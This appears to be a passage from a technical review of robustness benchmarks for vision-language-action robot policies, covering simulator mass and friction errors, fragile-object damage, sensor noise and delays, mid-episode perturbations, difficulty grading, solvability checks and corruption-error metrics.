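The physical values stored in a simulator can be far from reality. *Faster and Better?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for VLA models, found that a LIBERO plate weighs 11.52 grams in the simulator and 150 grams in reality. A gripper needs only 0.1 newtons per finger to hold the simulated plate. A hammer in RoboTwin weighs 1 gram instead of 600, and more than 60% of the places where RoboTwin's code creates a movable object use a default mass of 10 grams.

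Of the seven main perturbation suites, only THE COLOSSEUM and LIBERO-MOR change mass or friction. Appearance is easier to test because researchers can change the texture or lighting in almost any task and check the result by looking at an image. Friction matters only in tasks where something might slip, and an image doesn't show whether its value is wrong.

Rigid-body simulation also leaves out many effects of real contact. Morgan and colleagues list uncertain friction, compliance (the way objects and grippers give under pressure), force feedback and stick-slip motion as effects that Colosseum V2 doesn't capture. In *Objectives as Policies* (2026), robot programs that had worked in simulation succeeded in 32 of 40 trials on a real robot. A grasp on a 3D-printed cup was stable in simulation but slipped in reality, probably because a vision-language model had estimated the friction badly. Small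 errors in estimated friction may matter less. *SIMPACT* (2025) varied the friction coefficient in a pushing task and found that performance suffered only at extreme values, outside the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that its own vision-language model had estimated.

### Mass, friction and size in the Colosseum suites

THE COLOSSEUM samples the friction coefficient between 0.75 and 1.0. By the formula above, the most slippery object needs only a third more grip than the least slippery one. The masses vary much more, and each task has its own range. In the simulator's units, presumably kilograms, a hockey stick ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, a stick for dragging a cube from 0.5 to 2.5, a sponge and a spatula from 1 to 5, and a block the robot slides across the table from 1 to 15.

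Pumacay and colleagues give friction and mass results for four of these five tasks, leaving out the sliding block. On hockey and wiping a desk, the policies almost never succeed even without a perturbation, and the two 2D policies fail at all four tasks. That leaves two policies and two tasks to compare, with 25 episodes per condition. Success rates are in percent.

| Policy | Task | No change | New friction | New mass |
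|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | Drag a cube with a stick | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| PerAct | Scoop a cube with a spatula | 76 | 64 | 64 |
| RVT | Drag a cube with a stick | 84 | 88 | 88 |
| RVT | Scoop a cube with a spatula | 80 | 72 | 68 |

PerAct had the largest drop, from nine successes to three on the dragging task. This may be a real effect, since friction between the cube and the table changes how the cube moves, but RVT did slightly better under the same change. There are too few episodes to tell whether either factor matters.

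Changes in size can have much clearer effects. When the cube in the dragging task shrinks to as little as half its normal size, RVT's success rate falls from 84% to zero. When the knob in the oven-turning task varies between half and one and a half times its normal size, RVT's success rate falls from 88% to 28%. However, Pumacay and colleagues found that size mattered less on average than colour or lighting.

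In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues found that resizing the object the robot handles made no difference or even helped, because larger objects are often easier to handle. A bigger banana, for example, is easier to scoop. Random starting poses were much harder. They reduced ACT's success rate by a relative 21.8% with one arm and 40.9% with two, and $\pi_{0.5}$'s by 12.9% and 51.4%. The 51.4% drop was from a success rate of only 12.6%.

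### When the same image calls for a different action

A policy can see that an object is larger, so size fits the definition of covariate shift. Mass and friction fit it poorly, because they can change the correct action without changing the image. For an input $x$, an action $y$ and a mass $m$ that the image doesn't reveal, the correct actions follow

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, m)\,p(m \mid x)\,dm.$$

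If every pan in training weighs one kilogram, the policy learns the right action for a one-kilogram pan. Testing with an identical-looking two-kilogram pan changes $p(m \mid x)$ and therefore the correct grip. Pumacay and colleagues note that the gripper must adapt its force to the mass.

A policy that drops the heavier pan may have perceived the scene correctly, because nothing in the image indicated the extra weight. Unlike reaching for an object's old position, dropping the pan would not be evidence of memorization.

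To adapt, a policy needs information that becomes available only after contact. A force sensor in the wrist can measure the load, and touch sensors in the fingers can detect slipping. A policy without these sensors could use its recent history. If the arm rises less than commanded, or the object slides between two wrist images, the load is probably too heavy for the current grip. Once the input includes this information, it again determines the right action. The most basic VLA models receive only the current images, joint readings and instruction, which may not be enough.

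Training must also make such cues useful to the policy. The benchmark in *DynamicVLA* (2026) does this for friction by training on moving objects with coefficients from 0.5 to 1.5. It tests on values from 0 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.0. A sliding object slows down faster on a rougher surface, so a sequence of images can reveal friction that a single image cannot.

A robot can also avoid the problem by gripping every object hard. A grip strong enough for the heaviest pan also holds the lightest one, and a strong grip never breaks anything in a rigid-body simulator.

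### Damage from a firm grip

Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *MANIPHYSICSBENCH*, measured what this strategy would do to fragile objects. They added objects such as eggs, strawberries and paper cups to tasks in LIBERO and SimplerEnv, then checked whether policies could complete the tasks without damaging them. The simulator still treats the objects as rigid, so a separate calculation estimates the damage after each episode:

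1. The software records where the two fingers touched the object, in which direction they squeezed and how hard. Contact counts as a grasp if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds.
2. It builds a mechanical model of that grasp from the object's shape, wall thickness and published material properties, assuming standard silicone pads on the fingers.
3. A physics solver increases the load in the model until the object cracks or deforms permanently. This gives a damage threshold for that grasp.
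4. If the recorded force exceeds the threshold, the grasp counts as damaging. One damaging grasp is enough to mark the object as damaged for the whole episode.

The preservation rate is the share of successful episodes in which the object stays intact. For the six more fragile objects, it averages 27.9% across ten models on SimplerEnv and 15.1% across twelve models on LIBERO. All values in the table are percentages.

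| Object | SimplerEnv success | SimplerEnv preservation | LIBERO success | LIBERO preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45.0 | 1.9 | 22.9 | 6.1 |
| Boiled potato | 60.0 | 1.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Paper cup | 33.3 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| Cherry tomato | 73.3 | 88.6 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Strawberry | 55.0 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Portion cup | 23.3 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 57.1 |
| All six | 48.3 | 27.9 | 12.3 | 15.1 |

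The LIBERO average is based on only 106 successful episodes. The object was undamaged in 16 of them, and $\pi_0$ accounts for half of those 16. Five models, including OpenVLA-OFT, never completed a task with any of the six objects. These tasks are new to the models, so the low success rates reflect unfamiliar objects and scenes as well as the difficulty of gripping.

Park and colleagues found that gripper commands cluster near fully open and fully closed, with similar distributions for eggs, cherry tomatoes and walnuts. The high preservation rate for cherry tomatoes on SimplerEnv is therefore not a sign of gentle handling, since tomatoes mostly survive the same grip that breaks eggs. The gripper's controller pushes the fingers toward a target opening, and the force grows with the distance between that target and the point where the object stops the fingers. When the command is to close fully,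 the gripper squeezes any object between the fingers hard.

Missing information can't fully explain this behaviour. Park and colleagues chose objects whose appearance suggests how fragile they are, so a policy could learn from images alone to hold an egg more gently than a walnut. But standard training data often records the gripper command only as "open" or "close", so the policy never learns how far to close for a particular object.

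To test this explanation, they retrained one model, QwenGR00T, with closing targets suited to each object. On SimplerEnv, its preservation rate rose from 19.6% to 64.3%, but its success rate fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. The share of all episodes that ended with the task complete and the object intact rose from 13.9% to 25.0%. Almost all of that gain came from the boiled potato, for which this share rose from 0% to 58.3%. The model still broke every egg and crushed every cup it moved successfully. The retraining also changed the training data and settings, so the new closing targets may not explain all of the change.

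On a slippery ice cube with a friction coefficient of 0.12, the retrained model closed the gripper almost as far as the original model did and succeeded about as often, so retraining had not made it grip every object more weakly.

The preservation rates depend on the controller's strength and on the damage model. For eggs, the model predicted breaking loads in separate laboratory tests to within 8 to 21%, but Park and colleagues haven't yet checked its predictions with a real robot. The model also excludes damage from drops and impacts. The pattern of gripper commands doesn't depend on the damage model, so it is stronger evidence than the preservation rates that policies fail to adapt their grip.

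### Errors in position readings and commands

LIBERO-MOR tests mass and friction alongside errors in the robot's readings and commands. Chen and colleagues report retention averaged over seven models and three severity levels (mild, medium and strong). The last two columns give success rates for two of the models at each level. All values are percentages.

| Change | Average retention | $\pi_{0.5}$ | OpenVLA-OFT |
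|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the measured hand position | 39.1 | 68.5 / 48.0 / 31.0 | 52.0 / 24.0 / 11.5 |
| Delayed commands | 47.7 | 72.5 / 63.5 / 35.0 | 59.0 / 44.0 / 14.5 |
| New object mass and friction | 69.7 | 66.5 / 70.5 / 71.0 | 60.0 / 60.5 / 63.0 |
| Dropped commands | 70.2 | 73.5 / 76.5 / 72.5 | 64.5 / 70.0 / 64.0 |

Varying mass and friction probably hurts performance less than the 69.7% retention suggests, because both models do slightly better when the values vary by up to a factor of two than when they vary by at most a quarter. Most of the loss probably comes from the unexplained gap between clean and perturbed runs in this suite. The strong level is also mild in absolute terms, since doubling the mass of LIBERO's 11.52-gram plate gives 23 grams, less than a sixth of what a real plate weighs.

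The episode time limit may explain the gap. Chen and colleagues list a limit of 220 steps for every task, while other evaluations allow 600 to 900 steps for LIBERO-Long. If the 220-step limit applied only to the perturbed runs, most of the long tasks would fail under any perturbation. Those tasks are a quarter of the total, so success could not rise much above 75%. This is consistent with the 74 to 76% that $\pi_{0.5}$ scores under several barely noticeable changes, but not with the 93% it scores with five distractor objects.

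Success keeps falling as hand-position noise and delays increase. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 centimetres and 5, 10 or 15 degrees. A policy that relies on a reading five centimetres off may close the gripper beside the object.

The results for missing readings complicate this explanation. When Chen and colleagues replaced all the readings with zeros, OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA almost always failed. The other four models did about as well as they did with mild data loss, so they can apparently work from images alone. Yet noise in the hand position hurt all four. Plausible but wrong readings may disrupt a policy more than zeros do, or the noise may affect the test in some other way, for example through the software that converts each model's output into robot commands.

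Delays are harmful because the policy acts on images that don't yet show the effect of its latest commands. Suppose the hand moves one centimetre per step and commands take effect five steps late. When an image shows the hand five centimetres from the bowl, the commands already sent will carry it there. If the policy commands another five centimetres, the hand overshoots. Dropped commands are easier to handle, because the next image shows that the hand has fallen short and the policy can correct for it. Dropped commands hurt all seven models less than delays did.

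Random errors in the movement itself can also be severe. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reinforcement learning method for noisy conditions and adds zero-mean random noise to every action on LIBERO. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.4 | 52.3 | 20.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | 84.7 | 48.1 | 18.8 |
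| $\pi_0$ | 77.5 | 42.5 | 18.4 |
| OpenVLA | 53.6 | 39.2 | 11.7 |

The noise level is the standard deviation of the error. The errors have a mean of zero, so they partly cancel out. Over eight actions with independent errors, a typical total error is about 2.8 times that of a single action, while a steady movement covers eight times the distance. Small noise therefore does little harm during a long reach. It matters more near the object, where the intended movements are small and the fingers must be positioned accurately.

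At the same noise level of 0.1, OpenVLA-OFT scores 87.4% in this test but only 51% in LIBERO-MOR. The gap in LIBERO-MOR's baseline probably explains part of the difference, so neither score alone reliably measures how well the model tolerates noise.

### Changes partway through an episode

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests changes made during a task, such as moving a bowl while the robot is reaching for it. It runs episodes in pairs. In the first, the policy attempts the task without interruption while the software records its actions. In the second, the software restores the same initial state and replays those actions until the hand comes within 18 centimetres of a chosen object. The software then makes one lasting change to the scene, and the policy continues the task.

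Both episodes are identical up to the change, so earlier mistakes can't account for a difference in the outcome. *DynamicVLA* also disturbs objects during an episode, with scripted pushes and collisions, but doesn't make this matched comparison.

The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight changes: moving the target, moving its destination, shifting the camera, adding sensor noise, changing the lighting, changing the visual theme, adding distractors, and inserting an obstacle. None of the changes affects mass or friction. The starting scenes come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, so even the uninterrupted episodes contain perturbations and are harder than standard LIBERO.

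All fourteen policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows six of them. The first two columns of numbers are success rates in percent, and the rest are drops in percentage points for each kind of change.

| Policy | Uninterrupted | With a change | Target or destination moved | Camera or sensor noise | Lighting, theme or distractors | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
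| MolmoAct2 | 80.3 | 66.9 | 26.6 | 19.3 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79.7 | 65.7 | 24.2 | 23.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.3 | 43.2 | 33.6 | 32.0 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| X-VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | 52.4 | 43.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Fast-WAM | 42.0 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 35.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Moving the target was the most harmful change for eleven of the fourteen policies. X-VLA's large drop is consistent with its poor results when Ide and colleagues moved the target before the episode began. SmolVLA has the smallest overall drop only because it rarely succeeds even without the changes, which turn 56.1% of its successes into failures. MolmoAct2 loses 20.8% of its successes, the smallest share of any policy.

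The averages slightly understate the harm because they include episode pairs in which the hand never gets close enough to trigger the change.

A change partway through isn't necessarily harder than the same change at the start. Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran three policies on the 1,000 camera cases with the camera in its original place, moved from the start, or moved partway through. These are the success rates in percent:

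| Policy | Original camera | Moved from the start | Moved partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

Each policy did better when the camera moved later in the task than when it moved at the start, because the policy had already covered part of the distance using the familiar view. This especially helped X-VLA. In 106 cases, it succeeded with the original camera and with the later move but failed when the camera moved at the start. In 74 of those failures, the hand never came within 18 centimetres of the object. Much of the drop in performance from a camera change during a task thus comes from the same weakness that ordinary camera tests measure.

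The timing of the camera move also causes some failures. Across the three policies, 84 cases succeeded with the original camera and with the camera moved from the start, but failed when it moved partway through the task. One possible cause is that the robot finishes an action chunk planned for the old scene. For six policies with detailed records, the robot executed an average of 2 to 7.5 such leftover actions before the policy received a new image. But 13 of the 84 cases had no leftover actions, so they can't be the only cause.

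Shortening the execution horizon did not eliminate the drop in success caused by changes during an episode either. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tried 18 combinations of policy and horizon, and success rates were 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower with a change than without one. X-VLA performed much worse overall with a short horizon. When a change occurred during the episode, it succeeded 10.8% of the time at a horizon of two actions and 39.2% at sixteen.

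Repairing the images helped more directly with sensor noise. In 300 of the cases, X-VLA's success rate after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7% when software detected and cleaned up corrupted images, with no retraining. Its success rate without added noise was about 67%, so the repair recovered roughly a quarter of the loss.

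## Setting perturbation strength and checking solvability

A failure on a perturbed task means little unless we know how strong the change was and whether any policy could still have succeeded, and neither is easy to establish. For example, LIBERO-Plus puts a variant in its hardest level if four particular models all fail on it, but a newer model trained on similar changes solves at least three quarters of these variants in two of the four suites.

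### Strength in physical units

The most direct way to set a perturbation's strength is in degrees, centimetres or pixels. THE COLOSSEUM does this with one range per factor, sometimes adjusted for each task. But one range gives one success rate, so a policy that fails only at the far end can get the same score as one that fails occasionally throughout. Chen and colleagues avoid this in LIBERO-MOR by testing each perturbation at three fixed strengths.

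The labels mild, medium and strong aren't comparable across perturbations. At the strong level, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in 59.5% of episodes with heavily compressed images, but only 23.5% with a camera that shakes by up to 8.4°. This doesn't show that $\pi_{0.5}$ is more robust to compression than to shaking in general, since the strong level for shaking could just as reasonably have been 4°.

Sometimes the levels also differ in the type of perturbation. In the test of missing joint and hand readings, the mild level replaces 10% of the readings with the previous value, which is usually almost right. The medium level replaces half of the readings with zeros. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls from 61% to 33.5% between these two levels, and the zeros may contribute more to this drop than the number of missing readings.

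A higher perturbation level can even be easier. GR00T-N1.7, a VLA model from NVIDIA, succeeds in 72.0% of episodes with one distractor object, 78.5% with three and 81.5% with five. This is unlikely to be chance, because six of the seven models do better with five distractors than with one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger perturbation can incidentally help a policy along its path, but it is hard to see why clutter would help so many models. A fault in the test is at least as plausible. For instance, the software places distractors only where they won't collide with anything, so it might leave some out of a crowded scene. Counting the objects in each scene would show whether it does.

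The reason is clearer in Colosseum V2, where a larger banana is easier to scoop. A range from smaller to larger than normal mixes harder and easier tasks, so the average can hide the effect of size. Separate scores for smaller and larger objects would be more informative.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Testing several strengths shows how performance falls as well as how far. These LIBERO-MOR success rates, in percent, have very different patterns:

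| Policy and change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, motion blur | 56.0 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, motion blur | 63.0 | 63.5 | 53.0 |
| UniVLA, defocus blur | 52.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, camera shake | 72.0 | 63.0 | 23.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT declines gradually under motion blur, which is 5, 9 and 15 pixels wide at the three levels. The model loses about seven points per pixel between 5 and 9 pixels, and about four per pixel between 9 and 15. GR00T-N1.7 hardly changes until the strongest blur, where it still completes more than half of its episodes.

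UniVLA's success rate collapses under defocus blur somewhere between standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.7 pixels. Under motion blur, it is only 4% at the mildest level, five pixels, compared with 57% under faint random noise. The collapse must therefore happen below five pixels, but the test has no weaker motion blur setting to show where.

Uneven spacing between perturbation levels can make a collapse look sharper than it is. The camera-shake levels allow rotations of up to 0.7°, 2.8° and 8.4°, so the second interval is more than twice as wide as the first. $\pi_{0.5}$ loses about four points per degree over the first interval and seven over the second, so the contrast is much smaller than it appears in the table.

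Success can also fall suddenly without a sudden failure of vision when the simulator records only whether the whole task was completed, because small losses in accuracy compound over many movements. Suppose a task needs 20 correct movements in a row. If each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). If blur lowers the success rate of each movement to 90%, the task succeeds only about 12% of the time.

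### Levels based on four models

Fei and colleagues graded the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants by testing OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and UniVLA on them. A variant is Level 1 if all four models solve it, Level 2 if three do, and so on to Level 5 if none do. This puts a camera change and a reworded instruction on the same scale, which physical units can't do. But a variant's level measures how hard it was for those four models, which need not match the size of the change.

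The decline in success from level to level is partly built into the grading. In the runs used for grading, the four models' average success must be 100% on Level 1, then 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% on Levels 2 to 5, whatever the perturbations were. Fei and colleagues plot success against level and say the plot shows the effect of increasing intensity, but a falling curve for these four models is not evidence of that effect.

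The choice of models also affects which changes count as difficult. On the released camera variants, UniVLA succeeds 1.8% of the time and $\pi_0$ 13.8%. A variant in Level 1 or 2 needs a success from at least one of these two models, so if their success rates were similar in the grading runs, at most 15.6% of the camera variants could be in the two easiest levels. Even a slight camera movement would then usually count as at least moderately difficult, because two of the four models are sensitive to the camera.

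Grading with a different version of the same model could change many of the grades. The official LIBERO version of $\pi_0$, which solved 68.0% of the camera variants in Lyu and colleagues' tests, would move at least 54% of those variants to an easier level, with no change to the scenes.

Luck also affects a variant's level if each model attempts it only once. Suppose four models each have an independent 80% chance of solving a particular variant. It would be assigned to Level 1 about 41% of the time, Level 2 another 41%, and Level 3 or higher 18%.

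These labels can overstate a new model's weakness. A model that fails mostly on Level 1 and 2 variants may seem to fail under small changes, although some of those changes could be physically large ones that the four models happened to tolerate. The selection of variants also removed many easy lighting changes, so lighting makes up 11% of the benchmark instead of the 14% it would have with equal shares. The overall score can therefore understate an unusual weakness with lighting. Wang and colleagues similarly object that grading by several models can introduce bias and is hard to interpret.

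Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of the levels in *See What Matters*. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ and a compressed version of it on LIBERO-Plus's perturbed training data. The compressed version reduces each image from 256 visual tokens (the units in which the model processes an image) to 32. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Suite and policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
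|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 91.2 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 89.1 | 75.4 |
| Spatial, compressed | 92.3 | 93.4 | 90.3 | 85.9 | 66.0 |
| Object, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 95.1 | 94.3 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| Object, compressed | 93.9 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 85.2 | 77.0 |

On Spatial, the first four levels are almost equally easy for the full model. It also solves most Level 5 variants, so the four original models' failures there were mostly due to their weaknesses rather than impossible tasks. The comparison is uneven because the full model had trained on similar changes.

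The levels are still somewhat informative. Level 5 remains the hardest in every row, perhaps because it contains many new starting poses, which the LIBERO-Plus training data doesn't include. Starting poses are this model's weakest family on both suites. The levels also help in measuring the effect of compression, which on Spatial lowers overall success by only 1.2 points but Level 5 success by 9.4.

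### Levels that add one change to another

LIBERO-X sets difficulty without consulting any model. Its first three levels move objects slightly, move them further, and then rearrange them. Level 4 also changes colours, textures and sizes, and may introduce unfamiliar targets or lookalike distractors. Level 5 rewords the instruction on top of everything else. Wang and colleagues trained five models on LIBERO-X's own demonstrations and measured these success rates, in percent:

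| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 65.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 43.3 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| X-VLA | 30.1 | 22.6 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| $\pi_0$ | 29.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Average | 39.4 | 29.6 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 8.2 |

Success falls at every step for every model, as expected, since each level keeps the earlier changes. But the size of each drop depends on where the change comes in the sequence. Rewording the instruction lowers success by only 3.3 points on average, the smallest drop, because few successes remain by then. Those 3.3 points are 28% of the remaining successes, slightly more than the 25% lost when objects move further at Level 2.

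A single level can also combine changes of very different difficulty. At Level 4, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in 28.9% of episodes with lookalike distractors but only 7.2% with unfamiliar objects. The overall figure of 24.1% therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each kind of test.

The time limit also affects difficulty. Wang and colleagues set it at 1.1 times the average time a person took, to stop policies from succeeding through repeated trial and error. Success rises noticeably as the limit grows from 1.0 to 1.1 times the human average, and levels off only beyond 1.3. Some failures at Level 1, where objects have barely moved, are therefore slow attempts that might have succeeded with a little more time.

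### Evidence that a task is still possible

A perturbed task is solvable when the robot can physically complete it and the policy's inputs contain enough information to do so. For example, if a cereal box hides a mug from every camera, the mug is still within reach, but the policy may have no way to find it.

Scripted planners mainly test the physical condition. Pumacay and colleagues make their planner's waypoints move with the objects, and Colosseum V2's planners get exact object positions from the simulator. Such a planner would pick up the mug behind the cereal box without difficulty because it doesn't use images. A planner's failure is only weak evidence that the task is physically impossible, since a different grasp or route might have worked.

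Replaying recorded actions also doesn't test whether the camera images show enough to do the task. Fei and colleagues made their training data by running the original LIBERO actions in altered scenes and keeping only the successes. A successful replay is good evidence that an added object doesn't block the arm, but it would succeed equally well if every camera image were black. Replay also can't adapt when the target moves, so a failed replay doesn't mean the task is impossible. Fei and colleagues left scenes with moved targets out of the training data because automatically generated trajectories were unreliable in those scenes.

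These replays don't show that the test variants are solvable either. The selection procedure for the test set doesn't reject impossible variants, and any that exist would end up in Level 5. Feng and colleagues' results imply that impossible variants make up at most about a quarter of Level 5 on Spatial and a fifth on Object.

Human success is stronger evidence of solvability than a replay, because a person can look for the mug and change plans after a mistake. But the person may see more than the policy. In Wang and colleagues' work, operators controlled the robot through virtual reality, and the software produced the policy's camera images afterwards by replaying the operators' actions. To show that the images are sufficient, a person would have to complete the task using only those images. The person would also have to attempt the perturbed scene, since success in the original scene is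 no evidence that the task can be done after objects have traded places.

Another policy's success with the same inputs comes closest to the evidence of solvability a benchmark needs, and Ide and colleagues used it to choose their shifted positions. It can still mislead if the policy relies on memory. If the mug always stands in the same place, a policy can memorize that place and pick up the mug from behind the box without seeing it.

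LIBERO-MOR's strong level of instruction ambiguity deletes each descriptive detail with a probability of 92%. "The black bowl next to the cookie box" may become "the bowl", which fits both bowls in a LIBERO-Spatial scene. A policy then can't identify the target from the instruction and current images, and can do so only by recalling which bowl went with that layout in training. $\pi_{0.5}$ scores 60.5% across the four suites at the mild level and 64% at the strong level, so deleting more details didn't reduce its success. Success on these tasks shouldn't count as evidence that the instruction was sufficient.

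Designers can also rule out some impossible scenes in advance. In *Labimus*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated chemistry laboratory for a humanoid robot. They randomize where the instruments stand, but keep their outlines from overlapping when viewed from above. They also design the scenes to suit the robot's reach and the camera on its head. These rules prevent instruments from starting inside one another and help keep them within reach, but a tall flask can still hide a spatula from the robot.

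### Combining perturbations

Applying several changes at once also increases perturbation strength. In THE COLOSSEUM, applying every compatible perturbation together reduced the models' success rates by at least 75%. PerAct's success rate fell from 34.5% to 6.4%.

Pumacay and colleagues then trained PerAct on 100 demonstrations per task with all the perturbations switched on, which raised its success rate under these perturbations to 27.5%. Most of the original loss therefore occurred because PerAct hadn't seen the perturbations in training. They conclude that the perturbations also make the tasks harder, which would explain the remaining difference of seven percentage points. But the same number of demonstrations had to cover a much wider variety of scenes, so more data might have eliminated this difference.

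To find out whether two changes do more harm together than their separate effects would predict, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of perturbations, with 2,000 trials per condition. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with only the first or only the second, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Let $S$ be the sum of all four. If each condition has the same number of trials, a fraction $s_{11}/S$ of all the successes come from trials with both changes. The first change is present in a fraction $(s_{10}+s_{11})/S$ of the successes, and the second in $(s_{01}+s_{11})/S$. The interaction measure is the covariance between the two changes among the successes:

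$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2}.$$

Over the common denominator $S^2$, the first term becomes $s_{11}(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})$. Expanding both products cancels every term except two:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}.$$

The measure is zero when $s_{11} = s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, meaning that the second change removes the same share of successes with or without the first. A negative value means that the two changes together reduce success more than this equation predicts.

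For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of standard episodes, 85.75% with a new background, 57.3% with a moved camera and 37.7% with both. This gives $S = 2.7785$ and

$$\Delta = \frac{0.377 \times 0.971 - 0.8575 \times 0.573}{2.7785^2} \approx -0.016.$$

The result represents a substantial loss despite its small value. Without an interaction, the expected success rate for the pair would be $0.8575 \times 0.573 / 0.971$, or 50.6%, and the observed rate is 12.9 percentage points lower.

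The same calculation gives a shortfall of about 3 to 13 points for each of the fifteen pairs. Twelve are significant at the 5% level in Fei and colleagues' tests, and the three exceptions all involve lighting. The exceptions are weak evidence that lighting acts independently, because the tests use only the successes and would be more sensitive if they also used the failures.

Whether a pair of perturbations seems unusually harmful also depends on how one expects their separate losses to combine. Moving the camera lowers OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 39.8 points, and changing the starting pose lowers it by 58.0. Adding these losses predicts that the policy never succeeds with both changes, so its actual success rate of 19.05% looks better than expected. Multiplying the fractions of success that remain after each change predicts 23.1%, so the same result looks worse than expected. Multiplying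 is more sensible here because it can't predict a negative success rate, but it is still an assumption.

Fei and colleagues attribute the negative interactions to entangled representations, meaning the model doesn't process different kinds of change separately. A simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern. If a grasp tolerates a two-centimetre error, and a moved camera and image noise each shift the hand 1.5 centimetres in the same direction, the policy will succeed under either change alone but fail under both together. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but recording how far the hand misses the object under each change and under both would help.

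## Summary scores for robustness

Different robustness scores can rank the same two policies differently. In LIBERO-MOR, UniVLA's success rate falls by fewer percentage points than OpenVLA-OFT's under perturbation, but UniVLA keeps a smaller share of its original success rate.

### Corruption error in image recognition

Image-recognition researchers faced this problem earlier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which tests networks that name the main object in a photograph. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs, each at five severity levels. The networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions.

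For a network $f$, let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images it gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides this by the errors of a fixed reference network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{ref}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's error divided by that of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's error on each corruption adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

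A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate in general. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images and compares only the rise:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{ref}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{ref}}\right)}$$

The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an unambiguous version. The next table shows some of the original paper's results, in percent.

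| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from accuracy, and that robustness had barely changed. The last three networks in the table improve on AlexNet by both measures.

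### From single images to episodes

An image classifier processes a corrupted picture once and gives one answer, whereas a robot policy is exposed to the perturbation at every step, and its actions affect its later observations. An error on one image does no harm if the next image leads the policy to correct its aim, but it can ruin the episode if the arm has already knocked a bowl over. The episode failure rate is therefore not an average of errors on single images, and it also depends on the execution horizon and the time limit, which have no equivalent in ImageNet-C.

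*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) corrupts the sensor history that a forecasting model receives, keeps the quantity to be forecast fixed, and leaves closed-loop effects out of the score. Any change in error then comes directly from the corrupted input. Robot suites can't exclude closed-loop effects, because they also test whether a policy recovers from its mistakes.

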